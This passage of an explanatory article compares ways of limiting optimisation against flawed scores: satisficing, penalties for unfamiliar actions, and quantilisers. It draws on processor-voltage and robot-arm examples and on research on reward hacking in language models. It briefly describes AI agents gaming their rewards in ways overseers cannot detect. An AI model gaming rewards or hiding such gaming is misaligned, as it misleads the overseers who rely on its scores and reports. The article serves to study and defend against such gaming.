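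More search still helped slightly on average. Across 60 tasks and three kinds of checker error, going from 1 candidate to 75 reduced the share of runs that broke a limit from 10.3% to 9.1%. With a perfect checker, the same increase cut the share to 4.5%. But in one group of tasks involving human safety, going from 30 candidates to 75 raised the share from 10% to 18%. Improving the checker would help, and so might limiting the search.

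### Satisficing

Satisficing means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Suppose the owner of the earlier processor needs only 5 GHz. A search that starts at 1.00 V and rises in steps of 0.05 V can stop at 1.25 V, where the chip runs at 69 °C, 11 °C below its limit. A search that starts at 1.40 V and works down in the same steps would reject 1.40 V as too hot and accept 1.35 V, where the chip runs at 79 °C. Both searches satisfice, but the second leaves only 1 °C of headroom. This is the engineering version of the alignment objection that a good-enough solution can still be extreme.

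A threshold can also remove the incentive to game a measure, but only for those who can pass honestly. A commenter on *When to use quantilization* gives the example of teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. If every extra mark earns more money, they all have a reason to teach to the test. With a single pass mark, good teachers can expect to pass without this, but weak ones will still teach to the test.

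### Penalties for unfamiliar actions

An optimiser can also lose points for choosing options unlike those its model has learned from, where the model's errors are likely to be larger:

adjusted score = predicted score − λ × unfamiliarity

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) apply this to language models in *From Curiosity to Caution*. A scoring model rates many answers to each question, and the program returns the one with the highest rating. To measure how unfamiliar an answer is, they train a small network to predict the scoring model's internal features for typical answers. The network predicts poorly for unusual answers, so its error serves as the penalty.

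When the program chose by score alone, its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% when it chose from 512 answers. Adding the penalty raised accuracy at 512 answers to 81.1%. The scoring model was evidently a poor guide on a harder set of varied reasoning problems, where accuracy at 512 answers was 1.7% with the score alone, 11.0% with the score and penalty, and 22.1% when the program ignored the score and chose the most familiar answer.

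It is hard to find the right strength for the penalty without checking results against the truth. *MONA* (2025), a paper on preventing AI agents from gaming their rewards, notes that this is especially difficult when an agent's overseers can't detect the gaming. A penalty that is too strong also blocks real improvements. Yu and colleagues argue that methods which keep the whole distribution of answers close to normal block them too, because they penalise every unusual answer alike.

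Another approach is to choose a candidate at random, with better odds for higher scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this kind of hedging because true quality may rise at first and then fall as selection gets stronger. Khattar and colleagues tried it with 75 candidates. The share of runs that broke a limit fell from 7.8% to 5.2% when the checker's simulated arm responded too weakly, but only from 9.8% to 8.2% when its object positions were noisy. No single setting worked best for every kind of error.

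### Quantilisers

A quantiliser sets a firmer limit on how far selection can go. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) describes the proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor. The designer starts with a distribution of trusted actions, such as the settings experienced operators choose. The quantiliser ranks these actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities from the trusted distribution.

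This can make any action at most 1/q times as likely as usual. If harm is never negative, then

expected harm ≤ usual expected harm ÷ q

Suppose operators choose a dangerous setting once in 100,000 decisions, and q is 0.01. In the worst case, every dangerous setting scores in the top 1%, and the quantiliser picks one of them once in 1,000 decisions. A maximiser would pick a dangerous setting every time if one had the highest score. But if operators choose dangerous settings once in 100 decisions and those settings make up the entire top 1%, the quantiliser will always pick one.

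Choosing the best of N random samples has a similar bound, since it makes any action at most N times as likely. The bound gave the robot arms no useful protection, because they broke a limit in 10.3% of runs even without selection.

The bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is, but a penalty for unfamiliarity does not provide the same guarantee. *When to use quantilization* points out that an optimiser that maximises a score minus a penalty tends to settle on one action, which might do unlimited harm that the score does not count.

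### Objections to quantilisers

The first drawback is weaker performance. If scores in the trusted distribution are normally distributed, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 averages 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million options would typically be about 4.9 above it. That may be enough for choosing a cooling setting, but not for finding a rare breakthrough.

Quantilisers also depend on the trusted distribution. *MONA* argues that the right distribution and value of q are difficult to choose. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilisers give the best guarantee when an action may be much worse than its score suggests but not much better. If hidden losses have a known maximum, either imitating the trusted behaviour or maximising the score gives a better guarantee. If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited,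 only imitation has any guarantee.

Carey tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and an agent that maximised those points fell over. The quantilisers performed better than the maximising agents in all three tasks. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 was much better at hopping than plain imitation, but the quantilisers were somewhat worse than imitation at the other two tasks. The quantilisers only approximated the trusted distribution from recorded examples, so the theoretical guarantee did not fully apply.

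Repeated choices weaken the bound when harm comes from a combination of actions. With q = 0.01, a particular pair of actions can become 10,000 times as likely as usual, and a sequence of ten can become 10²⁰ times as likely. To keep the factor at 100 over ten choices, the quantiliser would have to pick from the top 63% each time, which is little better than imitation. It could instead choose a whole plan, but it would need a trusted distribution of plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated choices, but assumes a form of independence between costs.

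### What each approach assumes

| Approach | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Interlocks, trips and filters | Someone has named the harm, and the equipment can detect and prevent it in time | The harm is not on the list, or a sensor or model is wrong |
| Satisficing | The search reaches ordinary solutions before extreme ones | The search order favours extremes |
| Penalties for unfamiliar actions | The score is reliable for familiar options | A familiar option is harmful |
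| Quantilisers | Trusted behaviour is very rarely harmful | Harm comes from a combination of choices, or the task needs an exceptional solution |

Processors need both kinds of protection. If a fan fails, a voltage that has been safe for years can overheat the chip. A temperature trip will help then, but keeping the search close to past behaviour won't. The same trip would not have prevented the wear in Intel's processors, because high voltages can damage a chip that is cool and nearly idle. Keeping to the lower voltages and boost speeds of the previous generation, which Intel said was not at risk, might have prevented it, though the chips would have been somewhat slower.
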